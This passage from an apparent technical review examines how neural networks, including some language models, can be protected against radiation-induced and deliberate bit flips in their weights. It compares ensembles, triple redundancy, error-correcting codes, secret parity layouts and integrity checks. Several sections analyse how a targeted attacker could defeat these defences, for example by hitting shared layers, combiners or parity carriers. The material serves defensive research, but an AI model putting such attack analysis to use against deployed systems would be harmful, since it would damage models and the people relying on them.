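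This is good evidence about faults in the circuit, but it doesn't test flipped weights, because all the injected faults were in the configuration memory or imitated the failure of a whole member. A flip in one member's stored weights should also leave the other members unharmed, because each network has its own region of memory. But the flip stays there, and over time the other members' weights will flip too.

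### The combiner and its weak point

When all members are healthy, Gao and colleagues' combiner adds up their scores for each class and picks the highest total. Adding scores is less dangerous here than in the floating-point example because the networks use fixed-point arithmetic, which limits how large a score can get. The combiner also has two ways of excluding a faulty member:

- **Timers:** Each member normally finishes within a known time. If one finishes too early or too late, the combiner leaves out its scores.
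- **Mismatch counters:** The combiner compares each member's answer with the ensemble's answer. If a member disagrees more than four times in a row, the combiner stops using it.

If successive images were unrelated, a ruined member that disagrees 90% of the time would reach five mismatches in a row after about seven images on average, and one that disagrees half the time would do so after about 62. A healthy member that disagrees 8% of the time would take about 330,000. In a real image stream, difficult scenes tend to come in runs, so a healthy member would probably be excluded by mistake more often.

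The combiner is a single point of failure, and the extra circuits make it larger. *Diversity and Adjudication* warns that a complex combiner can fail and so defeat the purpose of diversity. Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping each of the combiner's 27,385 configuration bits. About 84% of the flips had no effect, and 4,255 changed at least one answer. Roughly a fifth of those 4,255 cut the ensemble's accuracy to below 40%, usually because the combiner got stuck on the first class.

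They fixed this with a second combiner. Each combiner outputs a class and its total score, and if the classes differ, a small circuit picks the class with the higher score. This works because every harmful flip they found made the faulty combiner's total too low. In the tests, the circuit always picked the fault-free combiner's class. Two combiners take slightly more than twice the logic of one, which is negligible compared with the logic in the networks.

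### Rebuilding one network from another

An ordinary ensemble has no way to repair a flipped weight. Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, add one. They train two networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and average their outputs. They also store the sum of each pair of corresponding weights:

δ = θ₁ + θ₂

If a flip damages the first network, subtracting the second network from the sum δ restores it (θ₁ = δ − θ₂). The same method restores the second network. If the flip damages the sum, adding the two networks again restores it.

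Before using a layer, the software checks whether the two sets of weights still add up to the stored sum. If they don't, it checks each network's layer against a stored checksum to find the damaged one. If both layers pass, the stored sum must be wrong. Until a damaged network is repaired, the system uses only the other one, so it can keep meeting its deadlines.

NAPER stores two networks and a sum, which take about 201% more memory than one unprotected network, compared with 200% more for the three copies in TMR. Its advantages over TMR are speed and accuracy. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks, NAPER took about 40% less time than TMR, both with and without bit flips. It needs one comparison to check for faults, whereas the version of TMR it was compared with needs two.

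The time saved lets NAPER use larger networks. At the shortest deadlines, its accuracy averaged 4.2% higher than TMR's across the networks and datasets tested. With 200 milliseconds per batch on CIFAR-100, a similar task with 100 classes, TMR reached about 67% accuracy, NAPER about 74% and an unprotected network nearly 75%.

But this comparison puts TMR at a disadvantage, because the software compares the copies every time it runs the network, and these checks can take up to 20 times as long as a repair. A satellite that scrubbed its three copies once an hour would avoid most of that checking time. Another method in the same tests used checksums and a clean copy on disk. It added less than 2% to memory use and was as fast as NAPER on MobileNet, another image classifier, though it sometimes missed deadlines while reloading weights. It also lacked the accuracy gain from combining two networks,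 which was 2.7 points for MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on CIFAR-100.

NAPER also tolerates fewer combinations of flips than bitwise TMR. It can repair any number of flips in a layer, but only if they all hit the same network or all hit the stored sum. Rajagede and colleagues tested bit error rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. The largest layers of a ResNet-20 each have 36,864 weights, or about 1.2 million bits in 32-bit form. At 10⁻⁵, such a layer would have about 12 flips in each network and 12 in the sum, so NAPER couldn't repair it. The good results at that rate suggest that the test damaged only one network at a time. Three copies with a bitwise vote would almost certainly correct all 36 flips.

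### Rounding in the rebuilt weights

Subtracting one weight from the sum doesn't always give back the other exactly, because floating-point sums are rounded. Rajagede and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose the two weights are 0.05 and 0.3. In 32-bit form they are about 0.0500000007 and 0.3000000119. Near 0.35, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds the sum to 0.3500000238. Subtracting the second weight gives 0.0500000119, which differs from the original in the eighth decimal place.

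An error of 10⁻⁸ won't affect accuracy, and it doesn't grow if the software rebuilds the same weight repeatedly, because the subtraction gives the same result each time. It could still cause a false alarm, because the rebuilt weights may not match the old checksum exactly. The software therefore has to allow a small tolerance or calculate a new checksum.

Rounding matters more in shorter formats. In bfloat16, numbers near 0.35 are about 0.002 apart, so a rebuilt weight of 0.05 could be wrong by up to 2%.

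The software could avoid this problem by storing the exclusive-or of the two weights' bits, which is 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Taking the exclusive-or of this value and either weight recovers the other weight exactly. This method takes no more memory than storing the sum and works for both floating-point numbers and integers.

### Ensembles in the memory of one network

An ensemble doesn't have to take more memory than the original network. In *E2CNN*, Ponzina, Peon Quiros and Burg (2021) prune a network to a fraction of its size, then train enough copies of the smaller network, each from different random weights, to fill the original memory. For example, two half-size networks or four quarter-size ones can replace the original.

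They addressed errors caused by power saving (a lower memory voltage or less frequent refreshing) rather than radiation. In simulations, the method allowed energy savings of up to 90% for AlexNet, 80% for LeNet-5 and 60% for three other image classifiers, with little effect on accuracy. Leaving out some ensemble members cut memory use by up to 54%.

Dividing the network too far reduces accuracy when there are no errors. On CIFAR-10, the original AlexNet was 85.2% accurate, an ensemble of two half-size networks was 86.6% accurate, and ensembles of four and eight still smaller networks were 85.8% and 81.6% accurate. But the ensemble of eight was the most accurate at the highest error rates, so the right number of members depends on how many wrong bits the designer expects.

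These tests are closer to accumulated radiation damage than Gao and colleagues' are, because the errors affect stored weights in every member at once. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, each of two half-size LeNet-5 networks with 8-bit weights would have about 23 wrong bits. Without an error-free majority, the ensemble has to average out moderate errors in all its members. This averaging is possible with integer weights, which limit the size of each error. Radiation would take seven months to produce that error rate even in memory like JASON-2's, so a satellite that reloads its weights regularly would benefit much less.

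### A formal check of soft voting

Testing can show that an ensemble usually survives the failure of one member, but it can't rule out an image on which the ensemble fails. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this by proof in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*.

They first ran ordinary tests with ensembles of five small networks that recognize handwritten digits. To imitate a failure, they replaced one member with a network trained without three of the ten digits. The largest drop in accuracy was 0.16 percentage points, and some ensembles improved slightly. This simulated failure is much milder than a flipped exponent bit, because the replacement still recognizes seven digits and gives sensible outputs.

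They then used Marabou, a program that can prove statements about networks, to search for any input on which the intact and damaged ensembles would give different answers. It found such an input for most ensembles and proved that none exists for some. The inputs it found were artificial, so they may look nothing like a digit. Marabou also ran out of memory on every convolutional network, the type most relevant to satellite images.

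The proofs also don't automatically apply to soft voting as used in the ordinary tests. Those tests averaged probabilities, but Marabou can't represent softmax, so Kovács and colleagues had it add up raw scores instead.

When a five-member ensemble averages probabilities, a failed member can at worst give 100% to the wrong class, which offsets a combined lead of 100 percentage points among the other four. The answer for a particular image therefore can't change if those four have an average lead of more than 25 points. In the intact ensembles, the average lead was between 84 and 98 points, so most of the test images would probably meet this condition. The guarantee covers any failure, including a flipped exponent bit, that damages only one member and leaves its output a valid set of probabilities.

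### The costs of using different networks

Using smaller members may reduce accuracy more on harder tasks than it did in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, going from 20 layers to 110 raised accuracy by only two points, and the ensemble easily made up that difference. Where size matters more, three small networks may not match one large one. All the direct tests here used fairly small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models.

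Each member also needs its own training, and every later update requires retraining and uploading several networks. Rajagede and colleagues note that training a second network from scratch can be difficult if the first needed a lot of computing power. They suggest retraining only some layers, but in their early experiments independent training gave the most accurate ensembles. Gao and colleagues couldn't predict which combination would work best without training and testing the candidates.

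The lack of repair becomes serious on a long mission. If each of three networks has ten million 8-bit weights, the low-orbit estimate gives 73 flips per network in five years. Assuming again that one flip in 100 ruins a network, each has a 52% chance of being ruined by then. The chance that at least two of the three are ruined is about 53%, so the ensemble is no safer than one network. Reloading the weights daily from a clean copy would reduce the chance that two are ever ruined at the same time to about one in a thousand. An ensemble therefore needs a reference copy, or stored information like NAPER's, as well as different members.

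Faults are also harder to notice in an ensemble than in TMR, where one differing bit reveals damage before it affects an answer. Healthy ensemble members often disagree, so the effect of a flip that lowers one member's accuracy from 92% to 85% can easily pass for ordinary disagreement. Gao and colleagues' mismatch counter is good at catching a ruined member but would rarely catch such a small drop in accuracy.

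Disagreement isn't a very good warning of ordinary mistakes either. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members and a reviewer who could check 10% of the answers. Choosing answers by disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than choosing them by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how widely that prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Neither measure can distinguish a difficult image from a damaged weight, but a checksum of each member's stored weights can, because it doesn't depend on the image.

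## Whether redundancy stops a deliberate attacker

Three voted copies protect very well against random flips, but they only double the number of flips that a precise attacker needs. In the 30-day example of ten million 8-bit weights, voting cut the expected number of wrong bits by a factor of about 20 million. The attack that ruins an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 13 chosen flips would need 26 against three voted copies.

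The formula 3p² assumes that the two flips are independent accidents, but an attacker chooses both. If the same bit is wrong in two of the three copies, the voter outputs the wrong value. With five copies, the attacker must flip that bit in three of them, and with 2m + 1 copies, in m + 1. The attacker's work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of copies, while the chance of a random failure shrinks exponentially.

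### How hard matching flips are to produce

Doubling the number of flips can more than double the difficulty, because Rowhammer works only on weak memory cells. Abumandour and colleagues model an attacker who has searched m pages of memory for weak cells and can place the victim's data on any of them. If a share p of cells is weak and the attack needs r exact bits, each on a different page, the chance of finding a suitable cell for every bit is

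(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

For 1 GiB of memory with 0.01 weak cells per million, the calculated chance that an attacker can flip a chosen bit is 0.26%, compared with 0.00017% for the same bit in two copies. Triplication therefore makes the attack about 1,500 times less likely to be possible. But the tested server had 37.4 weak cells per million. At that rate the chances are 99.99% and 98.5%, so triplication hardly helps.

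Voting works much better against an attacker who can't aim precisely. Abumandour and colleagues' own attack can use a flip anywhere in a network's biases, and on the real server about 14 flips landed in ResNet18 each time. A standard ResNet18 has about 4,800 biases, or 154,000 bits. If 14 flips fell at random across three copies of these biases, the chance that any two hit the same bit in different copies would be about one in 2,500. The voter would correct any flip that hit only one copy.

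These are calculations, and no published experiment seems to have attacked a fully triplicated network with chosen flips. The closest is *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), which proposes protecting the most sensitive weights with voted copies or ECC. A progressive bit search cut an unprotected ResNet-18's accuracy by 89%. Protecting 100 weights reduced the loss to 59%, and protecting about 1% of the weights eliminated it. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% with 1% protected. Because the protection could be either copies or ECC, these results are better evidence about which weights to protect than about how well a vote withstands matching flips.

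### Separate memories, frequent comparison and secrecy

If the copies are in separate memory chips, the attacker has to find weak cells in at least two chips and get the victim's data onto them. Rowhammer can't flip bits in a copy kept in flash or in the processor's own SRAM, although researchers have used lasers to cause faults in on-chip memory. Keeping different programs' data physically apart may be a better use of memory than extra copies. Abumandour and colleagues cite one such system, Citadel, which uses 7.2% more memory on average and would stop any Rowhammer attack from one program on another.

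The attacker must also corrupt the second copy before the first is repaired. Hourly scrubbing is frequent enough for most radiation upsets but too slow here, because the attack on the real server took 24 to 32 seconds once the attacker had prepared. Comparing the copies whenever the processor reads a weight leaves the attacker the least time. Mismatches can also warn of an attack. A network of this size on the ground should have roughly one flip a month or fewer, so several in a minute would strongly suggest an attack.

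Secrecy can restore the independence that the voting formula depends on. If the computer stores each copy in its own secret random order, the attacker can still flip bits but can't tell which bits correspond across copies, so F flips in three copies of N bits produce about F²/(3N) wrong voted bits. With N = 8 × 10⁷, a thousand flips would have about a 0.4% chance of changing even one voted bit. This slows memory access, and the computer has to keep the orders hidden from the attacker. Ordinary address randomization, which changes where a program's data sits each time it starts, is much weaker, and Abumandour and colleagues' attack succeeded despite it.

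### What an attacker has to do to an ensemble

Ensemble members have separate weights, and if they were trained from different random starting weights, their critical bits probably differ. An attacker would then have to search each member separately.

But members can share weak points. Flips in biases and normalization weights are dangerous in every quantized member, and an attacker can identify these parameters from the architecture. Almalky and colleagues argue that members fine-tuned from one public model may even share critical weights. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that networks with the same structure but different weights had many vulnerable code bits in common after being compiled into standalone programs. Different architectures should reduce this overlap, but a flip in an arithmetic library that all members use can damage them all at once.

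The number of members an attacker must control depends on how far ahead the right answer is. Moving one vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the lead by two. The attacker therefore needs two members if three agree, three if five agree, and one if the vote is already split two to one. In the earlier example of three networks with 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.6, a majority vote is right 94.5% of the time. An attacker who controls one member can reduce this to about 89% at worst, by making it copy any wrong answer given by either of the other two.

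Breaking two 8-bit ensemble members at 13 flips each takes 26 flips, the same number as breaking three voted copies. But the flips in the two members don't have to match, so the attacker has far more weak cells to choose from. For floating-point members, flipping one exponent bit in each of two would probably be enough. If the combiner averages raw scores, a single flip in one member can be enough. An ensemble is therefore probably easier to attack than three copies with a bitwise vote.

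The combiner may be an even easier target. Random flips rarely hit it because it is so small, but an attacker can choose it. In the FPGA ensemble described earlier, any of about 850 bits in the combiner would have been a suitable target. However, the combiner's small size also makes it easy to duplicate, check often or keep in protected memory.

There also seem to be no experiments on this question. Ponzina and colleagues studied errors from power saving, and Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER only with random flips. An attacker could defeat NAPER's repair method by damaging the same layer in both networks.

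### Aegis and its shared layers

The closest thing to an attack on an ensemble is a test of Aegis, a defence that lets one network produce its output at any of several layers. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attaches small extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers and chooses among them at random for each input. An attacker who damages the last layer then affects only the inputs that reach it. Aegis also trains the extra classifiers on simulated attacks, leaving the original weights unchanged.

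Wang and colleagues designed their defence, Aegis, to make attacks harder rather than impossible. It is mainly meant for targeted attacks, and it reduced the success rate of three such attacks by a factor of 5 to 10. Earlier defences could make targeted attacks easier. For example, one-bit weights greatly increase the number of flips needed to ruin a network's overall accuracy, but in the team's tests they reduced the number needed to plant a hidden trigger from 206 to 50.

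Aegis helped very little against flips in high-precision parameters. Abumandour and colleagues needed a median of four flips to ruin an ordinary ResNet18 and six to ruin one with Aegis. Most of the parameters they hit were in the first layers, which feed at least eight of the nine classifiers, so the classifiers failed together. Training the classifiers on this attack raised the median only to ten. An ensemble whose members share no layers avoids this weakness, but one that shares early layers to save memory would have it too.

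### Checking the weights for tampering

Integrity checks look for any change to the weights instead of tolerating it. Before deployment, the developer computes a signature, a short value that depends on all the weights. The computer recomputes the signature while the network is in use and raises an alarm if the value has changed. This can reveal even a targeted attack.

The signature has to cover every parameter. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences protect only the weights, and often only the layers or bits that a gradient search would choose, which leaves the biases exposed. The signature should also be cryptographic and use a secret key, because a plain sum detects accidental changes well but wasn't designed to detect deliberate changes that cancel out.

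A signature can't repair corrupted weights, so it works best with spare copies. If each of three copies has its own signature, the computer can tell which ones are intact without needing a majority. An attacker would then have to corrupt all three copies to leave the computer without good weights, and the signature checks would still detect the corruption. But as Wang and colleagues note, the checks add computation and need a trusted program to run them continuously.

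### Protecting the check itself

The checking program is also stored in memory, so an attacker can target it. Compiled networks are particularly vulnerable because the check is part of the same program as the network's instructions. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) flipped every code bit in 13 compiled image classifiers, one at a time. On average, 2.9% of the flips reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, and quantization gave little protection.

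For each input, their defence, BITSHIELD, calculates gradients that show how the weights in the last layer would have to change to turn the answer into a random guess. It adds up the sizes of these gradients and raises an alarm if the total is well outside the range for the training images. The calculation uses a checksum of the program's code as a key, so altering the code makes the result wrong, which usually triggers the alarm. Simpler checksum tests before each layer stop the program early if they fail.

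In simulated attacks on ten compiled classifiers, BITSHIELD reduced the average success rate from 98.8% to 2.5% and slowed the networks by about 2.5%. An attack counted as a success if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without detection. The average covers three kinds of attack. The two on code never succeeded, and the one on weights succeeded 7.5% of the time. When the weight attacker tried hardest to avoid detection, its success rate rose to about 15%, but accuracy still averaged around 53%, compared with 11% for unprotected networks. BITSHIELD detects attacks but doesn't repair the damage, so the computer still needs a clean copy to reload.

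### Several flips in one ECC word

Ordinary ECC makes attacks harder because it can correct isolated flips like those Lin and colleagues produced in GPUHammer. *DeepHammer* (2020), an early Rowhammer attack on networks, lists ECC among the possible defences.

Common error-correcting codes can repair only one flip in a word and detect two. With three or more, the hardware may miss the error or "correct" the wrong bit. Rahaman and colleagues tested a stronger code, which repairs two flips per block, and found that it wrongly repaired about 47% of blocks with three. Radiation rarely causes three independent flips in one word, but GPUThor showed that an attacker can.

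*DeepNcode* (2024) analysed 3,700 simulated attacks on 8-bit networks. Most of the changed weights had one or two flipped bits, and none had more than four. But a typical 64-bit ECC word holds eight such weights, so it can contain more flips than any one of them. The attacks also weren't designed to defeat ECC, and a different attacker could flip more bits.

### SANAI: a secret code inside the weights

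SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, combines a stronger code with a secret layout. It finds the most sensitive layers by fault injection and protects only the top few bits of their weights. The strong version of its code uses 88 parity bits to repair each group of 48 protected bits. It can correct up to 12 errors in the 48 if the parity bits are intact. SANAI takes no extra memory because it hides the parity bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers, called carriers, where small changes hardly affect accuracy.

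A secret key scrambles the parity and decides which weights share a group. Without the key, an attacker can't tell which flips would fall in the same group and overload it.

A ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes kept 95.0% accuracy at a bit error rate of 6% when 24.8% of its weights were protected, almost the same as without errors. The unprotected network fell to 15.0%. But the test assumed that errors hit only the protected layers and not the carriers, so the 6% rate applied to about a quarter of the weights, equivalent to about 1.5% of the whole network's bits. When errors also hit the carriers, a version with about 19% of its weights protected kept 89.3% accuracy at an error rate of 12%, compared with 93.1% when the carriers were clean. That is still a very good result for so many errors, but an attacker could concentrate on the carriers.

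The tests with chosen flips show how much the secret grouping matters. Rahaman and colleagues used progressive bit search to make 500 flips in networks with 10% of their weights protected. When neighbouring weights shared a group, the flips overloaded 22 groups in ResNet-18, and accuracy was no better than without protection. With the same flips and secret grouping, no group had more than three errors. The protected networks in this table all used secret grouping:

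| Network, ten-class photographs | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.1% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 94.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.9% | 64.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.0% | 10.3% |

The two compact networks did much worse, even though they used the stronger code. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached only 1.5% because the attack also damaged the 90% of its weights that SANAI didn't protect.

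For language models, SANAI guarantees protection against attacks that flip only sign bits. It can correct 12 errors in each group of 12 weights, so flipping every sign bit in a group does no harm if the parity is intact. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SANAI completely reversed an attack with 1.17 million sign flips. But the guarantee covers only the protected layers. Ten flips lowered the same model's MMLU score from 71% to 27%, and protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference because the attacked layer was still unprotected. Protecting 30% restored the full score.

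The guarantee doesn't extend to attacks that flip several bits in each weight. In Qwen2-0.5B, an attacker who knew the layout needed about 600 such errors to match the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected model. When the layout was secret, SANAI corrected every attack tried, up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who obtained the key could overload groups again, so the key needs at least as much protection as the weights.

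## Protection without extra copies

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) increases weight memory by 200%. Several other methods increase it by 12.5% or less, so triplication is worthwhile only where they don't provide enough protection.

### Error-correcting codes

The standard alternative to extra copies is error-correcting code (ECC). The common version is SECDED (single error correction, double error detection). *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) applies ECC to a network's parameters.

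SECDED adds check bits, each set so that a chosen group of positions has an even number of 1s. A small version for one 8-bit weight uses twelve positions, numbered 1 to 12, with check bits in positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the weight's bits in the rest. Every position number is a sum of some of these four numbers (3 is 1 + 2, and 11 is 1 + 2 + 8), and each check bit covers the positions whose sum includes its number. The weight's top bit is in position 3, so if it flips, checks 1 and 2 fail and the other two pass. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 3, the position of the error, and the hardware flips that bit back.

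With two flips, the failed checks would point to the wrong position, so SECDED adds one more check bit, which makes the total number of 1s in the word even. One flip makes the total odd. Two flips leave it even but make some of the other checks fail, so the hardware can detect that the word has two errors but can't locate them.

Longer words need relatively fewer check bits. For 64 data bits, seven position checks and one check on the total are enough, which is 12.5% extra memory. In the 30-day example of ten million 8-bit weights, the weights fill 1.25 million words of 72 bits each. A word has 2,556 possible pairs of bits, so the expected number of words with two flips is

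1.25 × 10⁶ × 2,556 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁸)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷

TMR leaves about 5 × 10⁻⁸ wrong bits, roughly a fourteenth as many as ECC, but both numbers are negligible. ECC takes 1.25 MB of extra memory here, and TMR takes 20 MB. ECC also detects two flips in the same word, so the computer can reload that word from a clean copy.

The difference matters more in memory like JASON-2's. Over five years with daily scrubbing, there would be about 1.3 words with two flips under ECC, compared with 0.1 wrong bits under TMR.

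### When one particle flips several bits

These estimates assume independent flips, so multi-bit upsets can make them far too low. The memory in the 30-day example has about 1.35 upsets, including those in the check bits. If 12% of them flip two neighbouring bits in the same word, the expected number of words that ECC can't correct is about 0.16, more than 200,000 times the estimate above. TMR doesn't have this problem if the copies are far apart.

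The usual remedy is the interleaving described earlier. If neighbouring cells belong to four different words, ECC can correct a burst of up to four adjacent flips. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, simulated this in a small SRAM. With the ordinary layout, ECC corrected 52% of two-bit upsets, 28% of three-bit upsets and 2% of eight-bit upsets. With interleaving, it corrected all of them. (The 52% is presumably so high because many simulated upsets crossed from one word to the next. In another of their comparisons, ordinary ECC corrected no two-bit upsets.)

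A stronger code is less attractive. One that corrects any two errors in a word needs about four times the circuit area of SECDED and still corrected only 52% of three-bit upsets.

Graphics cards have proportionally fewer check bits, typically 16 for every 256 data bits. Ko and colleagues point out that one failed driver circuit in high-bandwidth memory can corrupt 32 bits at once, far more than 16 check bits can repair. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics cards, memory errors that ECC couldn't correct interrupted the work 72 times in 54 days. Ko and colleagues link such errors mainly to how manufacturers stack this memory, so the 72 interruptions don't measure how often radiation flips bits.

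Some bits may not need ECC. Mubarik and colleagues tested 16 networks by flipping the same bit in every number in selected signals. Quality fell by less than 1% when the flipped bit was among the lowest four in bfloat16, the lowest six in 16-bit floating point or the lowest 15 in 32-bit. Leaving low bits unprotected made the ECC circuit 28% smaller. But most of the tests were on temporary signals, and the proposed design keeps full ECC for the weights.

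### Check bits hidden in the weights

SANAI, the defence described earlier, avoids ECC's extra memory by hiding the check bits inside the weights. In a test with 140,384 weights, Rahaman and colleagues hid 28 check bits in each group of 127 weights by moving about 11% of all the weights up or down by two steps. The code corrected every pattern of up to four errors per group that they tried. With five errors, it raised an alarm in 97% of cases and changed the wrong bits in the other 3%.

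Saving memory matters most when a network barely fits on the chip. Ordinary ECC would push such a network into external memory, and Rahaman and colleagues calculate that fetching the weights would then take 142 times as much energy.

A simpler method, Weight Nulling, replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit and sets the weight to zero when the parity is wrong. It cannot detect an even number of flips in a weight. In simulations by Ko and colleagues, it did not detect a quarter of errors in which two adjacent bits flipped.

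*ESupNNet* makes a reasonable objection to all methods that store check bits in the lowest bits of a network's weights. If the network can do without those bits, the designer could have left them out, so the check bits take up memory that could have been saved.

### Limits on weights and signals

Range limits keep a flipped bit from causing an enormous error, though they don't correct the bit itself. The developer runs the intact network on ordinary data and records the range of signals in each layer. In use, the program replaces any signal outside that range with the nearest limit or with zero. If a flipped exponent bit produces a signal of 1.7 × 10³⁷, a limit of 6 reduces it to 6, and the rest of the network can often tolerate the remaining error. Limits on the weights themselves, like those tested on LeNet-5, work the same way one step earlier. NaN needs a separate test because it is neither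 above nor below any limit.

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* describes several methods that limit the signals inside a network. Ranger limits the signals in selected layers, and ClipAct suppresses unusually large ones. FitAct learns a separate limit for each neuron, which adds about 6% to training time.

Limits suit classifiers better than regression networks, which predict a quantity. A classifier only has to give the right class the highest score, so cutting a signal from 9 to 6 often changes nothing. In a network that estimates house prices, the estimate depends directly on the size of the signal. A tight limit distorts correct estimates for unusual houses, and a loose one lets large errors through. Ma and Bloom (2026) make this argument in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. In their tests on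 six regression tasks, limits removed only 1 to 2% of the extra error that bit flips caused. However, these networks had 8-bit weights, which already have a limited range, so the result isn't evidence against limits in floating-point regression networks.

Ko and colleagues' method, RangeGuard, combines limits with ECC. It divides all possible values into 16 ranges and gives each range a 4-bit label. For each block of eight 32-bit numbers, the memory controller works out the labels, calculates 16 check bits from them, and stores the check bits but not the labels. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again. If one or two have changed, the controller uses the check bits to recover the original labels and replaces each damaged number with a typical value from its original range.

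The repair is approximate, but it works even if all 64 bits of two numbers are wrong. It fits in the check bits that graphics memory already has. It does not correct small errors that leave a number within its range. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy with the repair held at bit error rates up to 10⁻⁶, while some unprotected runs collapsed at 10⁻¹⁰.

Developers can also change risky weights slightly before deployment. A weight of 1.005 becomes NaN if its top exponent bit flips, but if the developer stores it as 0.9999, the same flip gives a huge number instead. In the semantic segmentation study, researchers tried this on four versions of their network and flipped the top exponent bit of the changed weights. In three versions, the share of wrong pixels fell from 89–100% to 65–80%, still too high for the network to be useful. In the fourth, it fell from 8% to 1%. Changing more weights could also ruin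 the network even without bit flips, and it cut one version's overlap score from 94.7% to 8.8%.

### Checksums on the arithmetic

Checksums can catch calculation errors, which ECC in memory can't. Suppose an input of 3 is multiplied by weights of 2 and 5. The outputs are 6 and 15, which add up to 21. Multiplying the input by the sum of the weights, 7, also gives 21. If a particle disturbs the second multiplication and changes its result to 19, the outputs add up to 25, and the mismatch reveals an error of 4. Position-weighted checksums, like those described earlier for stored weights, show which output to correct.

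Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020) extended this method to convolutions in *FT-CNN*. Their program runs the fastest check on every layer and the slower ones only after finding an error. On four image networks, it added 4 to 8% to the running time, while earlier checksums for matrix multiplication added more than 50%. Their analysis assumes at most one fault per convolution, which is realistic for brief pulses in the circuits because one layer takes a fraction of a second to run.

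A wrong weight in memory can pass the same test. If the 2 has become 9 before the program adds up the weights, the outputs are 27 and 15, which total 42. The weights now add up to 14, and 3 × 14 is also 42. To catch this error, the developer has to calculate the sum from the intact weights in advance and keep it safe. The expected total would then be 21, which doesn't match 42. Zhao and colleagues allow for sums prepared in advance, but they correct a wrong weight by reloading it from the stored model. *ESupNNet* concludes that checksums on convolutions are unsuitable for errors in parameters. That is fair only if the program calculates the sums from weights that may already be damaged.

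*Repair Brain Damage* (2026) proposes adjusting a network's weights after training so that they satisfy a set of linear equations, which can then be used to check for errors. In a simple case, every row of weights adds up to zero, and any other total indicates an error. The method can detect and correct errors in both the weights and the calculations without adding parameters, and it can correct more errors in larger networks. Detection takes little computation, but each correction requires solving an optimization problem, and the paper leaves speeding this up to future work.

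### Training with faults

Fault-aware training changes the network instead of its memory. The developer flips random bits during training, so training favours weights that still give good answers when some of them are wrong.

Vinck and colleagues tested fault-aware training on the two 8-bit classifiers from their fault-injection study. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, the small digit classifier tolerated over 50% more flips than without the training, and MobileNetV2 tolerated three times as many. This gain is modest compared with that of ECC, which can reduce the number of wrong bits by a factor of a million when flips are rare and independent. But fault-aware training needs no extra memory or hardware, and it also covers errors in temporary signals.

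Vinck and colleagues left out flips in the 32-bit biases and running totals because large errors there made training unstable. They assumed that hardware protects those values. They also ignored multi-bit upsets.

They report that fault-aware training did not reduce clean accuracy, but their experiment may not have tested this. They trained with the same number of flips as they used in each test. If they did the same for the test without flips, they compared two networks that had both trained without faults. A network trained to survive thousands of flips could still be less accurate when its memory is intact, and *ESupNNet* lists this as one of the method's three drawbacks. The other two are that retraining takes energy and that developers can't apply the method to a network they have already validated.

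### A supervising network

*ESupNNet* instead leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small second network that checks the original's output scores for signs of damage. In one example, a bit flip made a digit classifier label a 5 as a 7. The intact classifier normally gives 6 its lowest score when the image is a 7, but the damaged one gave 6 one of its highest. The second network learns such patterns from examples of intact and damaged outputs.

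In tests on five image classifiers, the supervising network increased the number of parameters by 0.32 to 1.13% and was right in 89.7 to 96.4% of cases. It missed 4.6 to 8.6% of the wrong answers that flips caused, and raised false alarms on 2.6 to 12% of correct answers.

At these rates, most single alarms would be false. Suppose a flip spoils one answer in 1,000. The best of the five supervising networks would usually catch that answer, but it would also raise about 26 false alarms. But if a flip spoils half of all answers, the network would raise an alarm on about half of all images, so several alarms in a row are a good reason to reload the weights, which the supervising network can't repair itself.

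The test also left out images that the intact classifier got wrong. Such mistakes can produce unusual scores too, so the false-alarm rate in use could be higher.

### Rebuilding weights from the intact ones

Projection Healing, the method that Ma and Bloom developed, repairs 8-bit weights without storing a copy. It relies on training the network so that the weights in each row follow a fairly smooth pattern, which a sum of 32 cosine waves can describe closely. A badly damaged weight then stands out from the pattern. The repair has four steps:

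1. Fit the cosine waves to the row.
2. Compare each weight with the fit. Square the difference and divide it by the square of the row's largest weight.
3. If one weight stands out strongly, leave it out and fit the waves again.
4. Replace that weight with its value in the second fit.

The second fit is necessary because the damaged weight distorts the first. The program applies the same procedure to the signals between layers, which removes some errors it missed in the weights. It can calculate the cosine waves from a formula as needed, so they take up no permanent memory.

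The method mostly catches flips in the top bit. A flip in the next bit changes the weight half as much, so the squared difference is a quarter as large, which is usually too small to trigger a repair. After allowing for false alarms, Ma and Bloom's program detected 77% of top-bit flips and 4% of next-bit flips. A more sensitive setting detected 27% of next-bit flips but increased the intact network's error by 6.6%.

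Ma and Bloom tested the method in simulation on six regression tasks, including estimating house prices, the distances of galaxies and the remaining life of jet engines. They measured how many bits could flip before the network's error grew by a set amount. That number determines how long a satellite can wait before reloading its weights.

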